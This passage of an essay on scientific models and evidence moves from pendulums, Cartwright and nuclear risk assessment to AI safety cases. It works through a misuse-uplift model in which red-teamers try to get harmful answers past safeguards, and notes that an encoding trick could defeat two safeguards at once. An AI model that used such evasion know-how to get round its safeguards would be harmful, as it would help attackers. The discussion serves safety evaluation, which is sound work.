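Scientists can also abuse provisos as excuses. Robert Millikan measured the electric charges on tiny drops of oil and found that they were all whole multiples of one smallest charge. Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments and found smaller charges. Millikan answered that dust might have settled on Ehrenhaft's drops, the drops might have evaporated, or the batteries might have run down. Ehrenhaft took great care to exclude such disturbances and still got his odd results. Nobody ever fully explained them, but other scientists could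 not generally reproduce them. Millikan's value held up in quite different applications, and he won the Nobel Prize. He had also left deviant measurements of his own unpublished, sometimes without even guessing what had gone wrong.

If scientists could always blame an unnamed disturbance, no failed prediction would count against a theory. Hempel thinks that in ordinary periods they look only for kinds of disturbance that accepted theories recognise, such as friction or magnetism, because they know how to check for those. He admits that scientists learn this habit in training and that nobody has turned it into an exact rule.

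Later writers disagree about how deep the problem goes. Lange (1993) uses the law that a metal bar expands in proportion to its rise in temperature. Taken literally, the law is false, because a strong enough clamp will stop a heated bar from expanding. If we add "unless something interferes", the law may mean only that the bar expands except when it doesn't. John Earman and John Roberts answer that once we clear up the confusions about such clauses, the remaining problem is scientific rather than philosophical, and it is up to physicists to find out what can interfere with a heated bar.

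Hempel's argument leaves room for valid predictions. He writes the double-star inference as a deduction from three premises: the theory, the state of the stars and the proviso. But he shows that the proviso has to come from somewhere other than the theory, and that it may be hard even to state precisely. With Newton's laws it can be stated as "the total force on each star equals the gravitational pull of the other", but whoever uses that premise still has to find out whether it is true.

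### Theories as collections of models

From the 1960s, Patrick Suppes and others developed an alternative, the semantic view. *Models and the Semantic View* (Thomson-Jones, 2012) describes it as the view that a theory consists, at least in large part, of a collection of models. On this view, Newton's mechanics is mainly a family of imaginary systems, such as two bodies that attract each other or a weight on a spring, and the equations describe these systems.

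Suppes also pointed out that scientists put raw observations through a "conceptual grinder" before comparing them with a theory. The student with the pendulum might time ten swings on six occasions, discard one run because somebody bumped the table, and get 20.3, 20.1, 20.4, 20.2 and 20.1 seconds on the other five. The average for a single swing is 2.02 seconds, and the student compares this small model of the data with the prediction. Ladyman, in *Idealization*, gives the common example of replacing scattered measurements with a smooth curve that passes within experimental error of them.

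Bas van Fraassen, who held the semantic view, argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that its models fit what people can observe. A student watching a pendulum can see where the bob is but cannot see the tension in the string. On van Fraassen's view, the student can accept a model of the pendulum while believing only that it gets the bob's positions right.

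Ronald Giere goes further than van Fraassen in one respect, because he lets scientists claim that a model resembles parts of the world that nobody can see. Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, describes how they get from a principle to a real object:

- They start with a general principle, such as Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration.
- They add a specific condition, for example that the force pulling a weight back to its resting place is proportional to its distance from that place. The two together define a model, the simple harmonic oscillator.
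- They interpret the model as a weight on a spring, although they could equally use it for a pendulum with a small swing or for a molecule made of two atoms.
- They pick out a real weight on a real spring and form the hypothesis that its motion is similar to the model's, in stated respects and to a stated degree.

Only the last step makes a testable claim about the world. Giere thinks the principles are true of the abstract models "in a fairly trivial way", because scientists define the models to fit them.

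Anyone who says a model is similar to a real system has to state in which respects, because anything resembles anything else in some way. James Watson built his model of DNA out of tin and cardboard. He was claiming that DNA resembled the model in spatial structure, not in material. The angles in his model were slightly off, but they were close enough to show that DNA is a double helix.

Some philosophers reject Giere's account of how models represent. Toon (2012) argues that it does not capture what scientists do when they use a model to represent the world, and Nguyen and Frigg, in *Scientific Representation*, find accounts based on resemblance unsatisfactory in general. They object to the idea that similarity explains how a model can be about something. This objection is compatible with the view that a scientist who has built a model must then find out how well it fits the world.

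In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Nancy Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws of physics "are true only of the objects in the model". Newton's first law, for example, describes a body with no outside forces acting on it, and there are probably no such bodies. Physicists gain generality by leaving out the other causes that operate in any real situation, and the resulting laws are not even approximately true of that situation. Cartwright contrasts these laws with phenomenological laws, which describe how particular kinds of things behave and can be true of real objects.

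Ladyman doubts that this contrast is sharp. Cartwright regards phenomenological laws, such as the law of the pendulum, as descriptive. But the law of the pendulum holds only for swings of less than about 10 degrees, and every phenomenological law needs some such restriction. This is a good objection to a strict division between fundamental and phenomenological laws, but it doesn't support the older picture, because it means that scientists idealise at every level.

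Physicists can even deduce a law that contradicts the theory they started from. They explain Kepler's elliptical orbits with Newton's law of gravitation. But by that law, the planets also pull on the sun and on one another, so no planet moves in an exact ellipse. To deduce an ellipse, a physicist has to assume that these other pulls do not exist.

The last step away from the older picture is to see models as depending less on theories. In *Models as Mediators* (1999), Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argued that models are partly independent of the theories used to build them. Giere agrees that a lot of science uses principles from several fields at once, or none. For example, someone who wants a more realistic model of a pendulum can add a term for air resistance. They may choose its mathematical form for convenience and get its size from measurement, so Newton's laws supply only part of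 the model.

Scientists can also use two contradictory models of the same thing. Engineers who study water flowing through a pipe treat the water as a continuous fluid. Physicists who study the random jiggling of pollen grains in water treat the water as a collection of molecules. Giere thinks the molecular model is closer to what water is, since it could in principle explain why the fluid model works. But nobody knows how to calculate the flow in a pipe molecule by molecule, so engineers sensibly use the fluid model even though they know it is less true.

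### An ideal pendulum and a real one

The law of the pendulum itself comes from a model. The bob is a point, the string weighs nothing and does not stretch, and there is no air. The derivation has four steps:

1. When the string makes an angle θ with the vertical, gravity pulls the bob back along its arc with a force of mg sin θ, where m is the bob's mass.
2. By Newton's second law, L d²θ/dt² = −g sin θ.
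3. For small angles, measured in radians, sin θ is nearly equal to θ. Replacing one with the other gives d²θ/dt² = −(g/L)θ.
4. Every swing that obeys this equation repeats after 2π√(L/g) seconds, however wide it is.

For a length of one metre, the calculated period is 2.006 seconds. Step 3 replaces the true equation with a slightly false one. At 20 degrees, θ is 0.349 radians and sin θ is 0.342, so the simplified equation makes the pull on the bob about 2 per cent too strong at the ends of the swing. Without the simplification, the period is longer by a factor of roughly 1 + θ²/16, where θ is now the widest angle. For a swing of 20 degrees to each side, the period is about 0.8 per cent longer, or 2.021 seconds.

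The simplified model's period of 2.006 seconds follows from its definition, so no experiment could show that it is wrong. Whether a real brass weight on a string behaves like the model is an empirical question. The student's measurement of 2.02 seconds shows that, at 20 degrees, the weight's period matches the model's to within 1 per cent but not to within 0.1 per cent.

A defender of deduction can put all this into a valid argument:

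1. The simplified model has a period of 2.006 seconds.
2. The period of this pendulum differs from the model's by no more than 1 per cent.
3. Therefore, the period of this pendulum is between 1.98 and 2.03 seconds.

This argument is about the real pendulum, and none of its premises is an idealisation. Giere concedes in a footnote that people can always redescribe a claim of similarity as a claim that some statement is true or nearly true, and that he cannot rule this out, but he thinks his own description is better overall. Under either description, the student has to measure the pendulum or explain why measurements of other pendulums apply to it, because premise 2 is Giere's similarity claim with the respect (the period) and the degree (1 per cent) filled in.

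### Adequacy for purpose

An error of 0.8 per cent does not matter to a teacher showing that long pendulums swing more slowly than short ones. But if a clockmaker used the simple formula to choose the gears for a pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side, the clock would lose about 11 minutes a day. The model and the pendulum are the same in both cases, so whether the error matters must depend on what the model is used for.

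In *Model Evaluation* (2020), Wendy Parker argues that it is usually a mistake to ask whether evidence confirms a model, since everyone already knows that some of its assumptions are false. Asking can also do harm, because people who think a few successful predictions have confirmed the model in general may trust it on matters where its simplifications make its answers wrong. She wants people to test the hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose instead.

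She defines adequacy in two ways. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose, even if it would usually fail. It is adequate in a context of use if people who use it in that kind of situation are very likely to achieve the purpose. Her example of the second kind is a computer model of storm surge, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. The model is adequate if forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center, using it with their usual method in their usual working conditions, will very probably predict correctly whether the water will pass certain danger levels in the next 48 hours.

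The definition mentions the forecasters and their method because adequacy depends on more than how closely the model resembles the sea. Parker says the model has to fit together with the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. Highly accurate equations may be useless as an explanation if the people who need it can't follow them. A simplification that does no harm with good starting data may magnify the errors in poor data. A model can therefore become inadequate when someone changes how they use it, even if the model and its target stay the same.

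The best test of a model is to use it for its purpose many times and count the successes. Scientists often can't do this. For example, they can't wait for a reactor accident to find out whether a computer model predicts where the radioactive material will go. Instead, they test the model indirectly, such as by checking how well it predicts the spread of other materials in other places. If those places are flat and the reactor is among hills, good results may be only weak evidence that the model will work for the reactor.

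Parker discusses a real evaluation of this kind by Haasnoot and colleagues (2014), who built a simplified model of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands to compare policies on floods and fresh water up to the end of the century. The model had to be fast because the planners wanted to try many policies within a five-year programme. Haasnoot and colleagues compared it with past water levels and with more complex models, and they asked experts and people with a stake in the delta whether its responses to changes, such as different dikes, were plausible. They concluded that the model was fit for its purpose but, as Parker notes, did not explain why passing these checks was enough. A deductivist would ask them to write out the step from the good results to that conclusion.

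Climate scientists have applied the same standard to a group of models. Some models in CMIP6, a recent international comparison, implied much more warming than decades of earlier research had. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other variables. This makes sense only if a model can be adequate for one purpose and inadequate for another.

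One worry about Parker's view is that its standard is too demanding, since evaluators often can't tell whether a climate model will predict the warming in 2100 to within a given margin. Parker suggests that they look for an easier purpose that is still useful, such as finding out which changes are possible. She accepts that they will sometimes find none, but attributes this to the state of our knowledge rather than a fault in her view. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, uses an example from research on microbes to argue that adequacy for purpose can be a poor standard for judging data when, as often happens, the people who produce the data are not the people who use them.

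### Cartwright's argument theory of evidence

Cartwright, who said that the laws of physics are true only in models, also holds that evidence needs a deductively valid argument. In *Evidence, Argument and Prediction* (2013), she asks what makes the result of an experiment in one place evidence that the same policy will work somewhere else. Under her "Argument Theory of Evidence", a fact is evidence for a hypothesis only relative to a good argument in which the fact is a premise or supports one. She defines a good argument as one that "has true premises and is deductively valid". Someone who has the fact but not the rest of the argument may have nothing relevant to the hypothesis.

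Cartwright's main case is the randomised controlled trial, in which researchers assign people at random to receive a treatment or not. She says that a good trial shows that a programme worked in the group the researchers studied. Many advocates of evidence-based policy treat such a trial as the best possible evidence that the programme works.

She explains why with an equation for how causes produce an outcome:

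y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Suppose the programme is extra tutoring. Then y(i) is the test score of child i, x(i) is 1 if the child gets the tutoring and 0 if not, a is a constant, and z(i) stands for all other causes of the score. The term b(i) is the number of points that tutoring adds for child i. This number varies from child to child because tutoring works only in combination with what Cartwright calls support factors. In an ideal trial, random assignment makes the two groups alike in b and z, so the difference between their average scores equals the average of b.

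Suppose that tutoring adds 10 points for children who attend regularly and nothing for the others. In a town where 80 per cent attend regularly, a trial will show an average gain of 8 points. In a town where 10 per cent attend regularly, the average gain will be 1 point, and in a town where nobody does, it will be zero. The trial's result was correct for the first town, and the same equation holds in all three.

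To get from "it worked there" to "it will work here", Cartwright offers what she takes to be the weakest valid argument that will do:

1. The programme can play a causal role there.
2. If it can play a causal role there, it can do so here.
3. At least some people here have the support factors that it needs.
4. Therefore, it will make a positive contribution for some people here.

A trial supports only the first premise. Supporting the second requires a good deal of theory, and supporting the third requires local knowledge as well. Organisations that collect trial results check how well researchers ran each trial, but Cartwright knows of none that collects the information needed to support the other premises. She compares an argument to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link, so an excellent trial does not help a town that doesn't know whether its children will attend.

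Cartwright thinks that running more trials in more places, which some people who distrust theory prefer, helps only if there is reason to expect the results to carry over. A long series of white swans does not establish the colour of the next one, although one good experiment can establish the charge of every electron. Others suggest running a trial where the programme will run. She replies that the people in the trial will not be exactly the people in the programme, and that circumstances change between the two. She wants anyone who thinks the groups are similar enough to state that as a premise, so that others can question it.

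Her standard has some odd results, which she accepts. There can never be evidence for a false claim, because a good argument in her sense always has a true conclusion. Nobody can be certain that a fact is evidence either, since they would have to be certain of all the other premises. In practice people stop at premises they regard as well established, and later in the paper she asks for "well-warranted" premises, although her definition requires true ones. This brings her close to Rushby, who allows a claim into the argument once the evidence for it passes a threshold. She also does not rule out good arguments that are not deductive, but she objects to inductive leaps that nobody has written down.

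Cartwright's two positions are compatible. The premises of the tutoring argument are claims about particular places, not universal laws, and they can be true even if the fundamental laws hold only in models. Her standard, however, excludes idealisations as premises, even those that are useful in calculation. "The string weighs nothing" is false of every pendulum, so no good argument in her sense can use it as a premise. But "The string weighs less than a hundredth as much as the bob" may well be true, and a physicist can use it to show that the string's weight changes the period by less than 0.1 per cent.

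The theory is about which facts support the truth of a claim. Cartwright treats whether anyone should believe the claim or act on it as a separate question. She says the answer depends on the consequences of believing it, such as whether someone will build a bridge that falls down if the claim is false.

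## The view that a safety case is a set of models

On the modelling view, a safety case for an AI system is a set of simplified representations that the developers build, check and join together. Most cases would need at least four:

- a model of how harm could come about, such as a list of the kinds of people who might misuse the system and the steps they would have to take;
- a model of the AI system, which might treat its safeguards as an obstacle that costs an attacker a certain number of hours;
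- a statistical model of the tests, which connects the results the testers got with how the system behaves in general;
- a model of the deployment setting, including how fast a new attack would spread and how fast the company would respond.

The central claim of the case is that these models are good enough together for a particular decision, such as whether to release the system. Developers can't always judge the models one at a time. Parker notes that large errors in one part of a model need not count against the whole if another part reliably makes up for them. For example, tests that make the safeguards look slightly too strong may do no harm if the developers have also assumed that attackers are far more skilled than they are.

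The best argument for this view is that developers have to simplify. Nobody can list everything that millions of people will do with a chatbot, so any manageable description of their use will be false in places. A reviewer who looks only for false premises will find some in every safety case, including the good ones.

### Who holds the view

Several writers put forward parts of the modelling view, usually without contrasting it with deduction. Nobody seems to defend it as a named position, the way Rushby and Bloomfield defend Natural Language Deductivism.

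*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why AI makes deductive safety arguments harder. Engineers could argue deductively about an aircraft control system because they had designed it to a precise specification and could predict what its parts would do. But companies find out what an AI system can do after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answers to mark it against, so they compare it with whatever it would replace. Lee and colleagues think this weakens the deductive basis of safety arguments and shifts the reasoning towards induction and statistics. They still want to keep deduction, though, and they treat models as part of a safety case rather than the whole of it, listing "model-based" evidence as one of seven kinds.

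Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, focuses mainly on the internal models that systems such as self-driving cars form of their surroundings. She argues that good predictions are not enough to make such a model adequate for safety assurance. A car may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but engineers also need to know how safety would change if visibility got worse on a particular road. She adds that simulations, hazard analyses, monitoring and safety cases often rest on different models, which may imply different conditions under which the car is safe.

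Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes to show that the risk of misuse is tolerably low, either because tests of dangerous capabilities show that the system could not help attackers much or because safeguards would hinder them. Both arguments need a model of what attackers would do, although the paper describes the result in the Ministry of Defence's words, as a structured argument.

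*Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, by Teixeira and colleagues, comes closest to the modelling view. They want safety cases to rest on models of AI systems with well-founded assumptions and measurable uncertainty, and use nuclear power as their example.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident with a method called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes how it works (the NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates nuclear power in the United States):

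1. Analysts list the initiating events, which are things that could start an accident, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water. They estimate how often each one happens.
2. For each initiating event they draw an event tree. Each fork in the tree stands for a system that should respond, and the two branches show what happens if it works and if it fails. A path through the tree is called an accident sequence.
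3. They use fault trees to estimate the chance of failure at each fork from the chances that pumps, valves and other parts fail.
4. They multiply the frequency of the initiating event by the chances along each path. Then they add up the results for all the paths that end with damage to the reactor core, which gives the core damage frequency.

Analysts also have to work out how uncertain the core damage frequency is. They don't know exactly how often a valve sticks, for example, so they can use a range of values for each input and report a range for the result. Further assessments then estimate how much radioactivity would escape and how it would affect people and land.

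In an illustration from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, a reactor loses its normal supply of water. Five other systems might keep the core cool, and their chances of failing are 95, 26, 12, 32 and 28 per cent. The core is damaged only if all five fail, and multiplying the figures gives about 0.3 per cent. If a plant lost its normal water supply once every ten years (an invented figure), this sequence alone would damage a core about 2.7 times in 10,000 years of operation.

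That would be too often by American standards. Teixeira and colleagues write that designers of new reactors must show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 per year. In its papers, the commission gives this figure a lower status than a legal limit. NRC (1997) traces it to a 1987 letter in which an advisory committee proposed it as a "subsidiary" objective, and NRC (1998) still ranked it below the public health goals.

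*Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) calls PRA "at heart, a systems modeling-based analytical approach". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used PRA since the late 1970s, though never as the only basis for a decision. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, critics complained that these assessments made major accidents look much rarer than a simple count of past accidents did, and that none had predicted what happened at Fukushima. George Apostolakis, one of the commissioners, thought the first complaint relied on an oversimplified analysis and the second misunderstood what PRA models are for.

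His second answer is partly right, because a PRA estimates how often accidents happen, not when the next one will occur. But multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the right answer only if each one is the probability that a system fails given that the earlier ones have failed. The tsunami at Fukushima flooded several backup generators at once, so analysts who treat generator failures as independent will greatly underestimate how often such accidents happen.

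PRA is a good precedent for the modelling view because regulators have used PRA models for decades while knowing that they leave things out. But it doesn't show that a safety case can do without deduction. The arithmetic in step 4 is deductive, and step 1 needs Rushby's completeness premise because the total leaves out any initiating event that nobody listed.

### The call for basic science

The nuclear commission's guide to PRA can set out which techniques, assumptions and approximations are acceptable at each step because physicists understand reactors. Teixeira and colleagues argue that there is no comparable science of AI, so writing a safety case for an AI system is like estimating the risk of a reactor without knowing nuclear physics. They conclude that nobody can currently make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI system with correspondingly high risks.

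They propose use-inspired basic research, Donald Stokes's term in a 1997 book for research that seeks fundamental understanding with a practical goal in mind. Louis Pasteur is the usual example, because he studied microorganisms both to understand biology and to solve public health problems. For AI, the practical goal would be a future safety case. Engineers would find out which assumptions they can't justify, and theorists would work on those. For example, if a safety case had to hold in many different settings, the engineers would ask the theorists for more general theories.

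The proposal is a research programme that has no results yet, and Teixeira and colleagues leave open which safety cases should guide it. If they are right about the state of the science, the modelling view has a serious problem, because someone who can't tell how far a model is from the truth can't tell whether it is good enough. Deductivists have the same problem, because they would have just as little evidence for their premises.

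### A risk model for misuse

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed model of this kind for AI in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They imagine a company whose AI assistant, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The company wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant increases expected annual harm by no more than an acceptable amount.

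First the company measures the safeguards. Experts write harmful requests, and members of a red team try to get the assistant to answer them. The company records how long each person spends and how many requests they get answered, and it scores how helpful each answer is compared with what the assistant would say without safeguards. It then combines the red-teamers' records into a single curve and extends the curve beyond the hours they worked.

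This result goes into what Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model, along with estimates by experts:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts per year | Experts |
| D | Damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| f(t) | How many novices give up after time t | Experts |
| p(t) without the assistant | Chance that an attempt of length t succeeds | Experts |
| p(t) with the assistant but no safeguards | The same chance with unrestricted help | Experts, using tests of the assistant's capabilities |
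| Q | Requests that a novice makes per day | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

The expected damage per year in any of these situations is:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The integral is the average chance of success across novices who give up at different times. The output is the uplift, which is R with the safeguarded assistant minus R without any assistant.

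To get the success curve for the safeguarded assistant, the company stretches out the curve for the assistant without safeguards:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the curve without safeguards and p_post is the curve with them. The equation means that a novice with r answers is equally likely to succeed with or without safeguards, but needs E(r) more time to get those answers when there are safeguards.

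Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 attempts a year and that each success causes $1 billion of damage. Half of the novices give up after 60 days and the other half after 180. Each request normally takes one day, and the safeguards add two more. A novice who spends 180 days therefore gets only 60 answers and does as well as someone who spends 60 days with an unrestricted assistant. Suppose also that nobody succeeds within 20 days, even with an unrestricted assistant.

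| | No assistant | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after 60 days | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Success after 180 days | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Average | 0.05% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Damage per year | $50 million | $600 million | $100 million |

The uplift is $100 million minus $50 million, or $50 million a year. The paper's formula for the damage without an assistant uses the "no safeguards" curve. This is probably a mistake, since the paper defines a "no assistant" curve but never uses it. As printed, the formula could never give a positive uplift, however weak the safeguards were.

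### Six assumptions, some of them false

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions of the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". A conservative assumption makes the risk look higher than it is.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
2. The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
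3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards.
6. Novices make a fixed number of requests per day and would gain little from making more.

Together, the second and fourth assumptions imply that the assistant doesn't encourage more people to try. Suppose that it actually raises the number of attempts from 100 to 150. The damage with the safeguarded assistant is then $150 million, and the uplift is $100 million, twice the model's estimate. If the company's threshold is $200 million, the false assumption doesn't change its decision, but if the threshold is $75 million, a company relying on the model releases an assistant that it should have held back.

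The fifth assumption can make the risk look too low. Suppose the safeguards add 20 days to each request. After 180 days a novice has only eight answers, so the model gives no chance of success and an uplift of minus $50 million, as if the assistant had prevented crimes. Real novices would stop using the assistant and do as well as they would have done without it. This matters if some novices know a way around the safeguards and others don't. If half need two extra days per request and half need 20, the model gives an uplift of zero when the right answer is $25 million. The company can correct this by never letting the success curve with the assistant fall below the curve without it.

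The models in the set also depend on each other. After deployment, the company would retrain its safeguards against newly discovered attacks every 24 hours. In the tests, it retrains them every 24 hours or whenever a red-teamer gets three requests answered, whichever comes first. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative because experts judge that a novice would not benefit from more than three answers a day. The tests are realistic only if this part of the model of harm is right. Otherwise, they may make the safeguards look too strong, because a real attacker could ask fifty questions before the next update.

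The model of the deployment setting simulates what would happen if someone published an attack that defeated all the safeguards. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the risk took three months to rise above the threshold, because novices need time to carry out an attempt. They conclude that one month is fast enough for a company to fix its safeguards or restrict access. That would be too slow for harms that take only a few days to cause.

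Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and want people to be careful with results that depend heavily on its details. They think even an uncertain model is usually better than none. They also warn that a company can't deal with the uncertainty just by making conservative assumptions everywhere, because the model would then keep producing false alarms.

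### Adding the premise that the model is adequate

A deductivist can accept every model in the set and still say that the case is a deductive argument. The company only needs to add a premise about how good the uplift model is:

1. The uplift model gives an uplift of $50 million per year.
2. The real uplift is no more than twice the figure that the model gives.
3. An uplift of up to $200 million per year is acceptable.
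4. Therefore, the real uplift is acceptable.

This argument is valid. Its premises don't include the assumptions that the number of attempts is fixed or that novices always make the same requests, so those assumptions can be false without making any premise false. The pendulum argument worked the same way, with the premise that the model's period was within 1 per cent of the real one.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues already contains a premise of this sort. It is a tree of claims, one of which is that the uplift model "conservatively estimates the current level of risk". The evidence for this claim is expert assessment of the six assumptions and of the numbers that go into the model.

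A modeller can reply, much as Graydon did about hazards, that this only moves the doubt into premise 2. To find out whether the real uplift could be three times the model's figure, the company has to vary the assumptions one by one, compare the model with other models and look for similar cases with known outcomes. Rushby's answer applies here too, because a reviewer can challenge a definite claim like "no more than twice" with a counterexample, such as the rise in attempts. "The model is adequate" is too vague to challenge in this way unless someone adds what the model is adequate for and how far off it may be.

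### Two safeguards

Premises that are almost true raise a harder question for deductivists. Suppose an AI system is trained to refuse harmful requests, and a separate program reads each answer and blocks harmful ones. Each safeguard fails once in 1,000 harmful requests. If they fail independently, both will fail on one harmful request in a million, because 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that one request in 10,000 uses a trick that defeats both safeguards, such as writing in a code that neither was trained to recognise. The safeguards fail independently on all other requests, and each still fails on one request in 1,000 overall. The chance that both fail is now about one in 10,000, plus a little less than one in a million for coincidences. This is about 100 times higher than the chance in the first calculation.

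The premise that the safeguards fail independently was right for 9,999 in every 10,000 requests, but the conclusion was wrong by a factor of 100. Tests might not reveal the mistake. In a test of 5,000 harmful requests, the developers would expect each safeguard to fail about five times, but they would have a 60 per cent chance of never seeing both fail on the same request.

For a modeller, this shows that checking for valid reasoning and nearly true premises isn't enough. Someone also has to work out which errors matter, because a small error in a premise can become a large error in the conclusion. Assuming independence was harmless when estimating how often the first safeguard fails, but it badly distorted the estimate of how often both fail.

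A deductivist can answer that the argument had a false premise, so it was unsound and nobody should have trusted it. It is also easy to repair:

1. At most one harmful request in 10,000 uses a trick that defeats both safeguards.
2. For all other requests, the safeguards fail independently.
3. Each safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 harmful requests.
4. Therefore, both fail together at most about 1.01 times in 10,000.

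This deduction is correct, and its conclusion is true of the example. A more cautious developer could drop the first two premises. If each safeguard fails at most once in 1,000 requests, then they fail together at most that often. This conclusion is much weaker, but it doesn't require their failures to be independent.

The repair is a good answer to the charge that deduction leads to false conclusions, but a weaker answer to the modeller's complaint, because the developers had to suspect a shared cause before they could write a premise about one, and they needed a source for the figure of 1 in 10,000. In practice they would do this by looking for attacks that defeat several safeguards at once. Clymer and colleagues avoid most of the problem by having the red team attack all the safeguards together, except account bans, so nobody has to multiply separate failure rates.

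### Can anyone verify a model?

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) raise an older objection to relying on models for public safety. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, they argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. They were worried about computer models that governments used to make policy, including those for a proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

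They say that people can verify something only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where the meanings of the symbols settle what is true. Suppose a writer says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and revise her paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete because it did not allow for this, much like a prediction that leaves out one of Hempel's provisos. Models of nature are open in the same way. Groundwater modelers, for example, need to know how easily water flows through every block of rock, but they can measure only small samples.

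Good predictions don't prove that a model is correct. If the writer stays home whenever it rains, finding the writer at home doesn't prove that it is raining. Similarly, a model can agree with the data for the wrong reasons, perhaps because two errors cancel out, and several models can fit the same data. Suppose a red team spends 100 hours on an AI system without defeating its safeguards. This result fits a model in which any attack takes about 1,000 hours, but it also fits one in which the safeguards are easy to defeat with an idea that the red team missed. The two models give very different forecasts for the month after release.

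Oreskes and colleagues also cite a review of five studies that compared the predictions of groundwater models with what happened later. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, either because the modellers had misunderstood the system or because conditions changed in ways they had not foreseen. Oreskes and colleagues suggest that many economic and "artificial intelligence models" cannot be verified either, though they wrote this long before today's AI systems.

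Not all other scientists accepted the argument. Rykiel (1996) reports that some ecologists consider validating a model essential and others consider it impossible.

Someone who judges models by their adequacy for a purpose can agree with most of what Oreskes and colleagues say. A company only has to show that its uplift model won't lead to the wrong decision about release, not that the model is true. That is easier to show, and the company can have good evidence for it without being certain. Deductivists can give a similar answer, since they don't ask for proof of their premises either.

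Oreskes and colleagues had already responded to a version of this reply. The researchers assessing models of the Yucca Mountain site had proposed that a model need only be "adequate" for a "given purpose", in their case compliance with federal regulations. Oreskes and colleagues object that this leaves open whether the regulations themselves are adequate. They also discuss a proposal to change the standard when the data are too poor to meet it, and ask who would decide what is acceptable.

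This is consistent with the idea of adequacy for purpose, because complying with a regulation and keeping radioactive waste out of the groundwater are different purposes. But it shows that somebody has to set the purpose before the modellers see their results. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer sets its own threshold by turning the risk levels in its safety policy into numbers. If the uplift came out at $250 million, a developer with a threshold of $200 million could strengthen the safeguards, or decide after the fact that $300 million was acceptable.

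## Proof from a specification, and systems that are trained rather than designed

Oreskes and colleagues allowed that people can verify things in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. Computer programs seem suited to this kind of verification because a program is a text that follows exact rules. Someone can write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do, and prove that the program meets it. Computer scientists call this formal verification. It is the closest engineers come to deducing that a machine will behave properly, and they have argued since the 1970s about how much such a proof establishes.

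### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the threat doubted it was real because international tensions were fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. The radar had picked up echoes from the rising moon, which the system's designers had not expected.

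Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, asks whether a proof of correctness would have prevented the false alarm. Nobody had tried to prove the Thule system correct, but Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, thinks that a proof would have made no difference. He describes verification like this:

1. The designers form a model of the problem. For a system that controls traffic lights, the model might include how long a car takes to cross the junction and how much metal it contains.
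2. They write a specification in the terms of the model.
3. They write a program in the same terms.
4. They prove that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification.

The proof connects the program to the specification, and either can be wrong. Smith imagines a program that takes a number C and must find two numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Someone proves that it meets this specification, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The proof was correct, but the programmer forgot to rule out 1. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14. Smith therefore wants computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

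He is more worried about the relation between the model and the world. Bicycles contain too little metal to trigger some traffic lights, and Smith once saw the cross-traffic get a green light when a slow tractor was only halfway over the junction. A proof based on a model without bicycles or tractors would not have revealed either problem. In the same way, a simplified argument for the Thule station might have gone like this:

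1. The program reports an attack only when the radar receives echoes of a certain kind.
2. Only missiles produce echoes of that kind.
3. Therefore, the program reports an attack only when there are missiles.

Formal verification could have established premise 1. The moon made premise 2 false.

Smith says simulations don't solve the problem, because programmers build them from the same kind of model. If the designers had forgotten the moon in the specification, they would probably have left it out of the simulation too. He thinks people trust most programs because they have used them for a long time in the settings they were built for, and that a proof is at best extra insurance. Nobody could get such experience with a system for fighting a nuclear war.

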